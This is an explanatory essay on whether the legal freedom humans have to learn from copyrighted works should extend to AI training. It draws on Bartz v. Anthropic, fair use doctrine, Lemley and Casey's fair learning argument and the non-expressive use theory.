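# Should legal privileges for human learning extend to machine learners?

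## What the law lets human learners do, and what training a model involves

Copyright gives authors control, for a limited time, over the copying, sale and public performance of their works, but it has never given them control over reading. Anyone who has a novel may read it, remember it and write differently because of it without owing the author anything. Companies now use novels to build generative AI models, which are programs that produce new text, images or music after a computer has processed a very large number of existing works. Authors have sued several of these companies. Some of the companies' defenders answer that a model learns from books much as a person does and should have the same freedom. Whether that follows depends on why people have this freedom, a question lawyers seldom had to consider when all learners were human.

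A student who borrows Andrea Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* from a public library and learns a way of ending chapters from it can use that technique in her own novel without a licence. Bartz can object only if the student's book copies hers. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, downloaded three copies of the same novel from pirate collections and later bought a print copy to scan. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), the company used Bartz's books, among a selection drawn from millions, to train language models. It did not have her permission, so it needed a legal excuse. The judge in the case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, held that fair use, the US defence that excuses some unlicensed copying, covered the training but not the permanent library of pirated books.

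So the student needed no excuse and the company did. At the outset the difference between them is that the company made copies.

### A privilege, not a right of access

People say loosely that the student has a "right" to read the novel. Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist, showed that the word covers several different relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* defines them. A person has a *privilege* to do something when she has no duty not to do it. For example, anyone may pick up a shell on a beach. A person has a *claim* when somebody else owes her a duty. An employee has a claim to her wages because her employer has a duty to pay them.

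The student's freedom to read the novel is a privilege, so she breaches no duty to Bartz by reading it. But nobody has a duty to supply her with the novel, and a publisher that lets it go out of print does her no legal wrong. Hohfeld's example was a shrimp salad whose owners tell a guest he may eat it if he can, without promising to let go of the dish. The guest wrongs nobody if he gets some, and the owners don't wrong him if they hold on to the dish. "Learning privilege" is a convenient name for the freedom to read, remember and draw on a work without the owner's permission, as long as the term isn't taken to imply a right to receive the work.

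Copyright lawyers have argued over this vocabulary. In *Readers' Copyright*, Jessica Litman (2011) describes how supporters of strong copyright cited Hohfeld to argue that readers have no rights, since owners have no duty to help them. She replaced the word "rights" with "copyright liberties", but did not concede that owners never owe readers anything.

Calling learning a "privilege" matters more for machines than for human readers, because a privilege is only the absence of a duty, and a thing that cannot have duties, such as a stone, lacks all of them. Current law puts duties on people and companies, not on models, so the question in *Bartz* was whether Anthropic had wronged anyone, not whether Claude had. In *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines*, the law professor Robert Brauneis (2024) says that computers are not moral agents and that the real comparison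 is between people who learn without computers and people who work out how to automate the job. Anyone who says that the model itself holds the learning privilege must also argue that a model is the kind of thing that could have had a duty not to learn.

### Why reading is free

In Section 106 of Title 17 of the US Code, Congress gave copyright owners six exclusive rights. Only the owner may reproduce the work in copies, prepare derivative works such as translations and film versions, distribute copies to the public, perform the work publicly, display it publicly and, for sound recordings, perform it publicly by digital transmission. These rights do not cover reading, listening or watching. A person who reads a pirated copy does not infringe copyright by reading it, though whoever made the copy may well have. Copyright owners asked for control over private performance and display. Litman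 thinks the request failed because everyone understood, at some level, that people should be able to enjoy a book without supervision.

The omission dates back to Parliament's Statute of Anne of 1710, usually counted as the first copyright act. Titled "An Act for the Encouragement of Learning", it gave authors exclusive rights over printing and reprinting. Litman recounts that anyone could still read a book aloud in public, resell it, abridge it or translate it, and that publishers had to give nine copies to libraries. In *Stover v. Lathrop* (1888), a federal court in Colorado wrote that the buyer of a copyrighted book may use it for reference, study, reading and lending, but may not copy it and put the copies on the market.

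The student is also free to use most of what she takes away from the novel. Section 102(b) of *Title 17* of the US Code excludes from copyright any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". Copyright covers the author's expression, meaning her particular words and some of the detailed structure. Nobody owns a premise, a fact, a technique for building suspense or a habit of writing short sentences. The line between ideas and expression is not always easy to find. The House committee behind the 1976 Copyright Act, whose notes accompany the US Code, thought that a writer who departs widely from a work still infringes if she takes its expression, while a composer who writes music inspired by a novel normally does not.

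Brauneis gives the example of a journalist who learned to write short, sharp sentences by reading Hemingway. A copyright plaintiff has to prove both that the defendant drew on the plaintiff's work and that the result is substantially similar to it. The journalist drew on Hemingway, but her news article is not substantially similar to any Hemingway novel or part of one, so she does not infringe.

The student's memory of the book does not seem to be a copy in the legal sense, although this has to be inferred from the definitions because the exclusive rights contain no rule about memory. To reproduce a work is to make a material object that holds it in a fixed form, stable enough for someone to perceive or copy the work from it, directly or with a machine, for more than a moment. Nobody can read or copy the book from the student's brain in this way. The exclusive rights do apply if she types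 out a chapter, which reproduces it, or recites it in a theatre, which is a public performance. This reasoning fits a trained model less easily than a brain, because engineers can store the model on a disk, duplicate it and query it.

Other rules lower the cost of learning. Under the first sale doctrine, the owner of a lawful copy may lend or resell it without permission, and libraries and second-hand bookshops depend on that. Brauneis cites about 2.98 billion loans from US public libraries in 2019, from a stock of about 1.77 billion items. Teachers also have modest room to copy. In 1976 representatives of schools, authors and publishers agreed on guidelines, which appear in the notes to the US Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights*. A teacher may hand out a complete poem of under 250 words or an article of under 2,500 if she decides to use it too close to the class to ask permission in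 time, and may do so at most nine times per course in a term. For her own research or preparation, she may copy a single chapter of a book. The parties meant these limits as a minimum, and courts can allow more.

### Where the freedom stops

The House committee declined to go further. It repeated its earlier view that a specific exemption for educational and scholarly copying "is not justified".

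Brauneis argues from rules like these that human learners have no blanket immunity, and that authors typically end up paying, directly or indirectly, for most of the works that formed them. For example, he writes, he may not photocopy a library's copy of Rachel Louise Snyder's novel *What We've Lost Is Nothing* to keep for study, even if nothing he writes will resemble it. (Many other countries do allow private copying, but they put levies on copying equipment and blank media and pass the money to authors and copyright owners.) Universities also face limits. Three academic publishers sued Georgia State University over 48 book excerpts it had copied for students, and after more than ten years the court found 37 of the uses fair and 11 unfair. It found the use of one chapter, 6.25% of its book, fair. It found the use of two chapters that made up 12.5% of another book unfair, along with the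 use of 1.58% of a handbook, largely because the handbook's publisher had proved that people paid to license excerpts.

His evidence about payment is rougher. The average American household owns 114 books, about 14.3 billion across all households, and Brauneis believes the vast majority were bought lawfully. He adds that 99% of households subscribe to a streaming service. These figures show that people buy a great deal of culture, but they don't measure how much of what a given writer learned came from copies that anyone paid for. An author also earns nothing when a used paperback is resold. Brauneis's claim therefore depends heavily on the words "directly or indirectly".

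The payments also buy copies or admission to performances, and nobody bills the student for what she learned. One of Brauneis's hypotheticals shows this better than his statistics do. A young writer makes an infringing copy of *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, learns from it and writes *For Whom the Ringtone Rings*. The new novel earns a million dollars in profits and, because schools switch to it, costs the old one half a million in sales. Brauneis concludes that, as long as the new novel is not substantially similar to Hemingway's, the copyright owner can recover no more in actual damages and profits than the profit on one copy of the old book. A court can make the writer pay for the copying but not for the learning. So Brauneis is right that learners have no immunity, but they pay for access, which a privilege in Hohfeld's sense never included.

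Learners can also be liable for copying a protected work from memory, even if they don't realise they are doing it. In *Fred Fisher v. Dillingham* (1924), Judge Learned Hand compared a repeating bass figure in Jerome Kern's song "Kalua" with one in an earlier hit, "Dardanella". Hand accepted that Kern had probably copied it unknowingly but still found infringement, though he awarded only the statutory minimum of $250. In *Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs* (1976), a federal judge in New York found that George Harrison had not deliberately taken "My Sweet Lord" from the Chiffons' "He's So Fine". But Harrison had known the earlier song and the melodies were practically the same, so the judge attributed the similarity to subconscious memory, which was no defence.

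The student may therefore remember as much of *The Lost Night* as she can, but if she reproduces a protected passage in her own novel, she is liable even if she doesn't recognize it. Developers who ask for the same freedom would, on equal terms, have to accept the same liability.

### How a developer trains a model on the same novel

Training a model means adjusting its numerical settings so that it predicts its data better. Developers first have to collect the files to train on. How Anthropic did this is unusually well documented, because the US District Court for the Northern District of California described it in detail. From 2021 the company downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from three online collections. In 2024 it began buying print books in bulk. Contractors stripped off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic put all of these files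 in a central library that it planned to keep indefinitely.

For each new model, engineers chose subsets of the library that they thought would give the best results and copied them into a training set. They came to especially value well-edited books, because customers wanted Claude to write well. They then cleaned each book by removing headers, footers, page numbers and other repeated text, which made another copy. In the next step, tokenizing, software split the cleaned text into short runs of characters called tokens and replaced each token with a number from a dictionary that Anthropic had drawn up. *The Lost Night* would become a long row of numbers. The computer copied such rows so many times during training that Anthropic called it impractical even to estimate the total.

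The step that people compare to learning comes after this. A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, which start out more or less random. Given a run of tokens, the function assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares this forecast with the token that Bartz actually wrote and computes a penalty, normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had given to the right token. If that probability was 0.02, the penalty is about 3.9. If it was 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7. Over a whole text the penalties add up to the loss:

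loss = − Σ log p(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

The program then calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in whichever direction lowers it:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss)

It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Predictions of the next word improve as the weights capture grammar, then facts, then some of the conventions of thrillers. A model that predicts well can write new text by producing one likely token after another. The procedure doesn't instruct the computer to store the novel, but some of the text may still end up in the weights. The judge in *Bartz* assumed, as the plaintiffs contended, that the finished models could recite works almost word for word.

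Image models learn a different task by the same kind of adjustment. The program adds visual noise to a picture, the model predicts a less noisy version, and the program changes the weights according to the error. Brauneis estimates that this creates twenty-five or more recognizable copies of each training picture. His estimate relies on a technical paper about how many passes a trained model needs to generate a good image, not how many copies are made in training. The computer makes many altered versions of each picture, though most exist only for an instant.

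### Why the copies raise a question that reading does not

When a developer downloads a novel to a server, it makes a material object from which anyone with access could read the book. Brauneis thinks this is almost certainly prima facie infringement, meaning infringement unless a defence applies, even if no human ever opens the file. The student read the novel without making any such object. Fleeting versions inside the machine may not count as copies, since the House committee, in its notes to the US Code, excluded from fixation anything "captured momentarily in the 'memory' of a computer", but the files in a stored library last much longer.

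How much the copying involved in training should matter depends on why the law leaves readers alone. If it does so to let people learn, then a copy made only so that a machine can learn looks like a technicality. But if owners have always been entitled to charge for copies like this, the developer is in the same position as a professor who photocopies a work.

In the United States the argument takes place inside fair use, the one exception broad enough to cover the copying of millions of whole works. Section 107 of the US Code directs courts to consider four factors:

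1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or serves nonprofit education;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work, where a novel generally gets stronger protection than a table of facts;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that portion was;
4. what the use does to the work's value or its potential market.

Congress did not say how much weight each factor should carry. The House committee called fair use an "equitable rule of reason", said that judges must decide each case on its own facts, and had "no disposition to freeze the doctrine in the statute" at a time of rapid technological change. The middle two factors are fairly easy to apply to *The Lost Night* because the book is fiction and Anthropic copied all of it. The serious disputes are about the purpose of the copying and which losses count as harm to the market. On purpose, developers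 say that building a language model is a wholly new use of a novel.

### Three grounds for the freedom

The comparison with human learning enters through the factor of purpose, and its strength depends on why people are free to learn from books. Section 106 omits reading from the copyright owner's exclusive rights without giving a reason. One possible reason is that learning is a valuable activity that takes a work's ideas without taking its expression, and the law protects that activity whoever or whatever carries it out. Another is that readers are persons, whose thoughts are their own business and whose lives go better for reading, and the freedom exists for their sake. Litman is close to this view when she insists that reading is good in its own right, even for people who will never write anything. A third, practical reason could be that owners and legislators could safely leave readers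 alone because people read slowly, forget most of what they read and write a handful of books in a lifetime.

For three centuries nobody had to choose among these three grounds, because the student qualifies for her freedom on all of them. She is learning, she is a person, and she is slow and forgetful. For a model trained on *The Lost Night*, the grounds can give different answers. The process ground covers the model if training is close enough to learning. The personhood ground excludes it unless models are persons. On the practical ground, the answer depends on how fast the model reads, how much it retains and how much it produces.

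These grounds also differ in what would change the answer. A function-based answer depends on what a learner does or can do, such as whether it extracts patterns without storing the text, or how many books it can write in a day. A substrate-based answer depends on what the learner is made of, such as living tissue or silicon. Someone who holds that only a living brain can read, for example, would not change her answer because the software improved. The process ground and the practical ground both give function-based answers, although they can support opposite conclusions about the same machine. The personhood ground gives a function-based answer if being a person depends on capacities such as feeling or having purposes of one's own, because a machine that had them would qualify. It gives a substrate-based answer if being a person requires being a living human, which would exclude every machine.

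## The view that learning is protected whoever does it

On the process view, the learning privilege protects an activity, and it makes no difference whether a student or a computer carries it out. If the student owes Bartz nothing for what she learned from *The Lost Night*, then Anthropic owes Bartz nothing for what Claude learned from it. In steps, the argument is:

1. Anyone may learn from a work without the owner's permission.
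2. Training a model on a work is learning, in the respect that matters to copyright.
3. The law should treat like cases alike.
4. Therefore developers may train models on works without the owners' permission.

The first premise describes existing law if "learn" means reading, remembering and drawing on a work. But the student's privilege doesn't allow her to photocopy a whole novel to study it, and a developer can't train a model without copying. So the argument also needs a premise that its defenders often leave out, that the law should excuse whatever copying a learner has to do to learn.

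### What the judge in *Bartz* accepted

Judge William Alsup, who decided *Bartz* for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, came close to accepting the whole argument. The authors suing Anthropic had raised the comparison themselves. They argued that training Claude on their books was like using the books to train any person to read and write, so they should be able to stop Anthropic from doing it. They wanted to show that training was not a new use of a book, since teaching people to write is a very old one.

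Alsup used the comparison against them, replying that authors cannot exclude anyone from using their works for learning as such. People may have to pay to get a text in the first place, he said, but charging them each time they read it, recall it or draw on it in new writing "would be unthinkable".

The authors also complained that Anthropic had trained its models to memorize the creative parts of their books, not only the parts that nobody owns. Alsup assumed that the models had memorized the books, because a judge deciding a case without a trial must read the evidence in favour of the losing side. He still thought it was the same argument, and that someone who memorized all the modern classics for their exceptional prose and then wrote in a blend of their styles would not infringe either.

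Alsup's concern was what the model gave its users. Anthropic had put filtering software between Claude and its users, and the plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had ever given anyone an infringing passage. Alsup wrote that if it had, this would be a different case, which they remained free to bring.

The comparison with a well-read person is weaker here than it seems, because a model's weights, unlike a person's memory, are a file on a disk. Alsup ruled that if training reasonably required copies, inside the model or anywhere else, those copies served a transformative use, meaning one with a new purpose. He did not rule that the weights contain no copy. His ruling therefore excuses copying, which human memory doesn't involve.

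The authors' third argument was that computers should not be allowed to do what people do. This challenged the premise about like cases, and Alsup never answered it in general terms. He discussed the decision the authors had cited for it, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, in which a federal court in Delaware rejected fair use for a company that had trained a legal search tool on a rival's system. He pointed out that the tool wrote nothing new and competed with the system its developer had copied. He then compared Anthropic's models to a reader who hopes to become a writer. His order is the best-known judicial statement of the process view, but in it he assumed, without arguing for it, that machines and people should have the same freedom, so it offers little to persuade someone who believes that the freedom belongs to persons.

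Alsup used the comparison again when he considered market harm. The authors predicted that models would produce an explosion of competing books. Alsup assumed they were right, but answered that they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Another judge of the same court rejected that answer two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

One can also reach Alsup's result without comparing models to readers. Lee (2025), in *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, traces the use of very large datasets back to university researchers, who discovered that models improved as the data grew. He argues that the purpose of the copying, at universities and companies alike, is to develop new AI, and that this purpose is transformative in its own right. On this argument, a developer could win even if training were nothing like learning. But it would win for developing new AI, so the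 argument doesn't support the view that learning is protected whoever does it.

### Why the pirated library was different

Alsup had said that readers may need to pay to get a text, and he applied the same principle to Anthropic. The company argued that downloading pirated books was a necessary step towards training, so whatever excused the training should excuse the downloads. Alsup treated the library of pirated books as a separate use, because Anthropic had kept books even after deciding never to train on them, and hundreds of its engineers could make copies for other purposes. He quoted Anthropic's statement at the hearing that people can't take any textbook they want by claiming a research purpose, because that would destroy academic publishing.

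The company had other ways to get books. It later spent many millions of dollars on print books, many of them second-hand, and in 2024 the man it hired to obtain books emailed major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. Alsup allowed the company to keep scans of the books it had bought, because each scan replaced a paper copy that the company then destroyed. But he said that buying a book later did not remove the company's liability for stealing it earlier, although it might affect the damages.

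This is close to what the law gives a human learner. The student may buy a used paperback and owes Bartz nothing for what she learns from it. If she makes a pirated copy, she is liable for the copy but not for the learning, like the young novelist in Brauneis's hypothetical about *For Whom the Bell Tolls*. Alsup made the same distinction in Anthropic's case. He found the training fair, even though some of the training copies came from pirated files, but not the pirated library.

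Alsup ordered a trial on the library, but the parties settled instead. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026, after Alsup had retired. *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (Pawlak, 2026) reports that she overruled all 53 objections. The dispute may continue, since Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) lists several appeals against the approval.

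The claims over training had already failed when Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The authors' lawyers, in Lieff Cabraser's *Historic Anthropic Copyright Settlement Receives Final Approval*, describe the deal as resolving claims that Anthropic unlawfully acquired books, so the payment was not for training. Anthropic is paying $3,000 a book, which is far more than the cover price and is 2% of the $150,000 maximum that a US court can award for a single work. Unless one of the challenges undoes the settlement, appeals courts won't review Alsup's ruling on training. Other judges may find his reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

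### Copying to reach what nobody owns

Lemley and Casey (2021) give the fullest argument for the missing premise about copying in *Fair Learning*. They start from the rule that nobody owns ideas, facts or methods. People can learn these by reading a work, but a machine-learning system has to copy the whole work to learn them. Banning that copying would therefore give the copyright owner control over things that the law leaves to everyone.

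American courts had already excused some copying for this reason. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the games company Accolade had copied Sega's software to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The copies contained a lot of protected code, but Accolade wanted the technical requirements, which Sega did not own. The appeals court held that the copying was fair use because Accolade had no other way to learn them.

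Lemley and Casey propose to generalize this. If someone copies a work to learn and use its unprotected parts, the first fair use factor, purpose, should presumptively favour the copier. It should not matter that the work is a novel or that the system copies all of it. Market harm should outweigh the presumption only if the use interferes directly with the work's core market, and lost fees for training licences would not normally count. Their favourite example is a self-driving car, whose developer copies photographs of stop signs so that the car will recognize them, and has no interest in how the photographer framed or lit the shot.

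They are much less sure about systems that learn to produce art. They say the fair use question should become "much tougher" if a developer trains a system to write songs in the style of Ariana Grande. They can see a case for protecting even this, since people learn music by singing other people's songs, and a court could allow the learning and judge only the output. But a system designed to produce new Taylor Swift songs seems to them more like a substitute than a transformation, and they doubt that fair use would protect it if its songs came too close to hers.

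Anthropic's models are closer to the song example than to the stop-sign example. Lemley and Casey supposed that the developer of a text generator would want to know how people string words together in ordinary conversation and would not care whether the prose was good. Anthropic cared a great deal about that and, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, prized books like the plaintiffs' for their creative expression. The company could reply that good prose is largely a matter of technique, which nobody owns. Alsup thought something similar when he described the models as distilling grammar, composition and style from thousands of works. Still, a developer that picks books for the quality of their expression can't easily claim to be as indifferent to it as the maker of a self-driving car. *Fair Learning* gives Anthropic an argument, but it also identifies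 this kind of case as a hard one.

Lemley and Casey also made a practical argument, which has held up less well. A training set contains works by thousands or millions of owners, so they thought that nobody could license them all. If permission were required, the training wouldn't happen and nobody would be paid. This is still plausible for photographs scattered across the internet, but doubtful for books. Alsup noted that another large technology company had made a training deal with a major publisher, and that Anthropic might have done the same if it had kept talking. In the settlement, owners also came forward for about nine-tenths of nearly half a million books. A $3,000 payment is a much stronger reason to come forward than a small licence fee would be, but the response shows that the owners of most of these books can be found.

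### What it means to treat people and machines alike

The law professor Ryan Abbott has turned the premise about like cases into a general principle, legal neutrality, under which the law should not discriminate between human and AI behaviour. Lemley and Casey reach the same conclusion about copyright: "We don't think the law should treat robots and humans differently." They add that each should be entitled to learn in the way it naturally learns.

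People naturally learn from a book without copying it and machines don't, so there are two ways to treat them alike. The law could apply the same rule to both, so that neither may copy a whole book without permission or a defence. Or it could aim for the same result, adjusting the rules on copying so that both can get at the ideas. The process view needs the second approach. The principle of equal treatment doesn't settle which approach is right, because a judge who refused to excuse any of Anthropic's copies could also claim to be treating the company exactly like the student.

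Brauneis calls the second reading "perceptual parity". On this view, a computer has to copy a work before it can process it at all, so the copy is a technicality and the law should treat the processing as reading. The technology industry was making this argument well before the current lawsuits. In January 2020 the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, told the US Patent and Trademark Office that "to read is not to infringe". It reasoned that because people don't infringe when they read to learn, AI doesn't either, as long as the developer keeps its copies to itself. OpenAI has relied on fair use, and in January 2024 called training on publicly available internet material fair under "long-standing and widely accepted precedents".

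A more popular version appeared on social media in December 2023, when Daniel Jeffries, a defender of AI training, wrote that journalists at the *New York Times* never paid the Hemingway estate for learning to write short, sharp sentences. Brauneis answers that this is almost certainly false, because at least one of them must have bought a Hemingway novel, and part of the price would have gone to the estate in royalties. He is right about the money, but Jeffries could fairly reply that the journalist paid for the book and paid nothing extra to learn from its style.

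Brauneis's main reply is more damaging. He argues that if a copy made for a computer counts as mere reading, every other limit that copyright places on learners disappears along with the limit on copying. A developer could copy a whole book without permission instead of buying it, because the copying would count as reading. It could also use a pirate site, because a person who reads a pirated book doesn't infringe. Human learners don't have this freedom to copy.

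*Bartz* shows that a court can accept much of the comparison with human learning and still require developers to buy the books. But Alsup could do both only because he didn't rely on the idea that training is reading. On that theory, a developer who downloads a pirated novel, trains on it and immediately deletes the file has done nothing wrong. Alsup considered almost exactly this case and called such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing", at least where the developer could have bought the book, although he didn't need to decide the point because Anthropic had kept its files. A defender who agrees with him has to explain why the download is theft but the later copies made for training are a technicality. The natural explanation is that the download replaces a sale and the later copies don't. That distinction is sensible, but it depends on the owner's market, not on whether the machine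 is learning.

The reading theory also depends on an account of training that doesn't fit the facts in *Bartz*. As Brauneis describes the theory, the computer processes its copy once and is then done with it, like a person who has watched a film. Anthropic copied each book more times than it could estimate and meant to keep its library forever. If someone photocopied every book she borrowed and kept the copies, saying that she had only read the books would be a weak defense.

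Brauneis accepts that people and models are alike in one important way, since both gain the ability to produce new works partly through exposure to old ones. But he doubts that changing one rule is the right response to that likeness. He cites the legal scholar Carys Craig, who argues that changing a single rule in isolation is unlikely to make the law neutral between technologies, and that lawmakers have to compare each user's whole situation in light of copyright's aims. Human learners have free reading, cheap second-hand books and libraries, but they may not copy the library's books to keep. A developer that asks for the free reading and an exemption from the copying ban is asking for better terms than human learners have.

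### If a company may copy, may everyone?

Atkinson starts from this view in *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can't You?*, a summary of his longer article *Unfair Learning*. He takes each argument that AI companies make for fair use and applies it to people. The companies say they turn books into something new. People who read and then write do this too, and because they can't memorize most of what they read, their work is more likely to be original. The companies also say they extract ideas and leave the expression behind, but people are less likely than a model to repeat a paragraph word for word. And if a model's output doesn't harm the market for books, a person's surely doesn't, because no person can write hundreds of novels a minute. Atkinson concludes that if these arguments entitle companies to copy the internet, they entitle everyone else to do so too.

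He concludes that society has to choose whether to exempt both AI and people from copyright's limits on copying, only people, or neither. Exempting both would mean that nobody ever had to pay for a book or a film again, so he recommends exempting neither, which he thinks has always been the law.

This works well as a reply to perceptual parity, because if downloading a novel for a computer is only reading, it is hard to see why downloading it for a person isn't also only reading.

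This objection has less force against *Fair Learning*, because Lemley and Casey want the principle to cover people too. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, research scientists photocopied articles from a chemistry journal to keep in their files or take into the laboratory, and the courts held that this was not fair use. Lemley and Casey think it plausibly should have been, since the scientists wanted the data, not the prose, and could lawfully have written the results down by hand. They would also protect people who copy footage of a historic event to find out what happened, and people whose computers must copy a book to display it. They would not let everyone copy films freely, because most people who copy a film want to watch it and enjoy its expression.

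A reader who wants both to learn from a book and to enjoy it is a difficult case for the process view. The student might make an unauthorized copy of *The Lost Night* to study how Bartz ends her chapters. Like Anthropic, she is after a technique that nobody owns, but she will probably enjoy the book too. If her wish to learn is enough, aspiring novelists may copy any novel they like. If her enjoyment disqualifies her, the machine is exempt only because it can't enjoy anything. That may be a good reason to exempt it, as supporters of the non-expressive use view think, but it is a difference between the machine and the student, and the process view is supposed to rest on what they have in common.

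Atkinson's list leaves out an option close to what Alsup decided. The law could require everyone to start from a lawful copy, then let them make whatever further copies learning requires. Authors would keep the sales they have now, and people would gain a little freedom, for instance to scan a paperback they own and throw the paper away. Alsup's reasons for allowing Anthropic's scans would apply to anyone who did the same.

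This would leave open whether borrowing is enough. Anthropic told the court that it could have scanned books on loan from libraries, as Google did for its book search engine, without buying anything. Alsup answered only that it hadn't. Brauneis may not photocopy the library's copy of Snyder's novel, so if a company could scan that copy to train a model, the law would favour the machine over the human author. Brauneis worries that such an exemption would speed up the replacement of human authors by machines. To be consistent, a believer in the process view would extend the exemption to him too, but libraries would then become a free source of permanent copies for anyone who wanted to learn from them.

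### A right to forbid learning

Some authors and publishers instead want the power to refuse to let AI train on their work. In an April 2025 essay, the blogger giovanh calls this a "learning right". Owners could let people view a work while forbidding anyone to train AI on it, and could sell the two permissions separately. Some say they already have this power. In October 2024 Penguin Random House introduced a copyright notice that forbids using its books to train AI, and the chief executive of the Society of Authors welcomed publishers' use of such notices. The Authors Guild has lobbied for legislation clarifying that AI developers need permission, and for a collective scheme to sell that permission.

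giovanh sympathizes with artists who fear that companies will use their work to replace them, but thinks that this remedy would be a disaster. The essay's argument from existing law is much like Alsup's: learning isn't among the acts that copyright reserves to owners. The essay also accepts the limit that Alsup drew, and calls training on pirated books plainly illegal. It is less convincing when it says that training involves no copying because the finished model doesn't store the works. Developers make plenty of copies before there is a finished model, and Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models did store books.

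The more ambitious claim is that no legislature could create a right to control learning that applied only to machines. An AI system is a tool, giovanh argues, so the real distinction is between a person with a tool and a person without one, and people have always used tools to learn. Any rule that restricted training because it is learning would also restrict human learning, even with a clause stating that it didn't. If people needed a licence for everything that influenced them, only large companies could afford to make art.

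If this were right, even someone who cares only about people would have a strong reason not to restrict machine learning. But the Penguin Random House notice is evidence against it. The notice cites Article 4(3) of a 2019 European Union directive, which lets owners withdraw their works from an exception for text and data mining, meaning the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Europeans can still read Penguin paperbacks without a licence after the owner has refused mining, so a legislature can restrict automated copying without mentioning learning.

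The line would still burden some people. A literary scholar who runs a thousand novels through a program to see how chapter endings have changed is learning with a tool that such a rule might cover. Exceptions for research could protect the scholar but might not protect an amateur doing the same thing at home. A right to forbid training need not affect ordinary reading, but it could easily restrict the growing number of people who learn with the help of a computer.

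It is also unclear whether authors would gain much from such a right. giovanh quotes Katharine Trendacosta and Cory Doctorow, who expect the companies that commission creative work to demand the training right in their standard contracts. They write that some games companies already require voice actors to begin each session by recording a waiver of any control over training on their voices. A company that had collected enough of these rights could train a model on its own artists' work and then stop hiring the artists. This argument is about bargaining power, so it would hold even if training were nothing like learning. It counts against giving each author a right she can sign away, but it has less force against the kind of collective scheme the Authors Guild wants, if the law guaranteed authors a share of the money that they couldn't sign away.

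## The view that machine reading does not count as reading

Developers can also defend training by denying that their machines read anything. On the non-expressive use view, copyright owners may object to a copy only if somebody will experience the work's expression through it. The student experiences *The Lost Night* when she reads it, whereas Anthropic's computers turned the novel into rows of numbers and calculated with them, and nobody had to read the copies. This argument doesn't require developers to show that training resembles human learning.

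### Copies that nobody reads

In *Copyright for Literate Robots* (2015), the law professor James Grimmelmann traced how American courts came to this view "almost by accident." They started from the idea that an author puts something of her own personality into a work and a reader responds to it personally. Grimmelmann calls someone who reads this way the romantic reader. Judges rely on this idea of reading when they decide whether one work infringes another. In a 1960 dispute over fabric designs, Learned Hand asked whether an ordinary observer would regard the "aesthetic appeal" of the two as the same. A computer that indexes a book has no personal response to it, so by this standard it isn't reading.

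Grimmelmann traces the idea through several technology cases. In *Sega v. Accolade*, Accolade's staff took Sega's games apart, but they weren't playing them for fun, and Accolade's customers never received Sega's creative work. Google won the right to copy millions of pictures for its image search because the small versions it displayed served as pointers to the originals. Turnitin, a plagiarism checker, archived school essays and compared new ones with them. Some students sued and lost, and the court remarked that the company's employees did not read the archive. Grimmelmann thinks this should have been irrelevant, because if catching plagiarists justifies the copying, it makes no difference whether software or a person compares the essays. An early ruling in the Georgia State case went further and excused excerpts that the university had uploaded but no student had downloaded.

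Google Books was the largest of these projects. Working with major libraries, Google scanned more than twenty million books, most of them out of print, without asking the owners of those still in copyright. Anyone can search the scans for a word and see which books contain it and how often. For many books, Google also shows snippets, a few sentences around the search term. Researchers can use the collection to find out, for example, when people stopped writing "the United States are" and started writing "the United States is".

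The Authors Guild sued Google over its book-scanning project, and in 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that the project was fair use. Google had copied whole books, but Judge Pierre Leval gave more weight to how much of each book the public could see. People could get facts about a book and snippets of its text, which were no substitute for the book. Leval accepted that authors might lose some sales, for instance when someone who needed one historical date found it in a snippet. But copyright doesn't protect that sale, because the author doesn't own the date.

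In the article attached to *Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2019), the copyright scholar Benjamin Sobel identified a point this reasoning leaves unexplained. Leval counted it in Google's favour that the company showed no snippets from dictionaries and cookbooks, where a few lines may be all a person wants. If owners have an interest only in their expression, it is hard to see why Google should have withheld the facts in a cookbook. Leval seems to have cared about lost sales as well as expression.

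He also said that the project tested the boundaries of fair use, and in 2018 the same court ruled that another company, TVEyes, had crossed them. TVEyes recorded some 1,400 television and radio stations so that its customers could search the broadcasts. A trial judge had excused this in 2014, partly because nobody else had built such a database. As Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the US Copyright Office, recounts in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use*, TVEyes let its customers play the clips they found, and the appeals court thought they were paying for Fox's programmes. Computers did nearly all the watching, but the comparison with Google Books failed because people watched too.

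### From the cases to a rule

The law professor Matthew Sag coined the term "non-expressive use" in 2009. His *Non-Expressive Use* defines it as copying for purposes that do not communicate a work's expression to any human reader. Sag argues that such copying should generally not infringe, because copyright protects expression as people experience it. Oren Bracha, another supporter of this view, compares a copy that nobody will experience to a book used as a doorstop.

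In *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI*, Sag (2024) applies the rule to generative models. He thinks training them should generally qualify, as long as the models do not pass on the original expression in their training data to new audiences.

This gives developers a reason why they may copy a whole book when the student may not, a reason that was hard to find under the process view. The student would read her photocopy and so get from it what Bartz sells.

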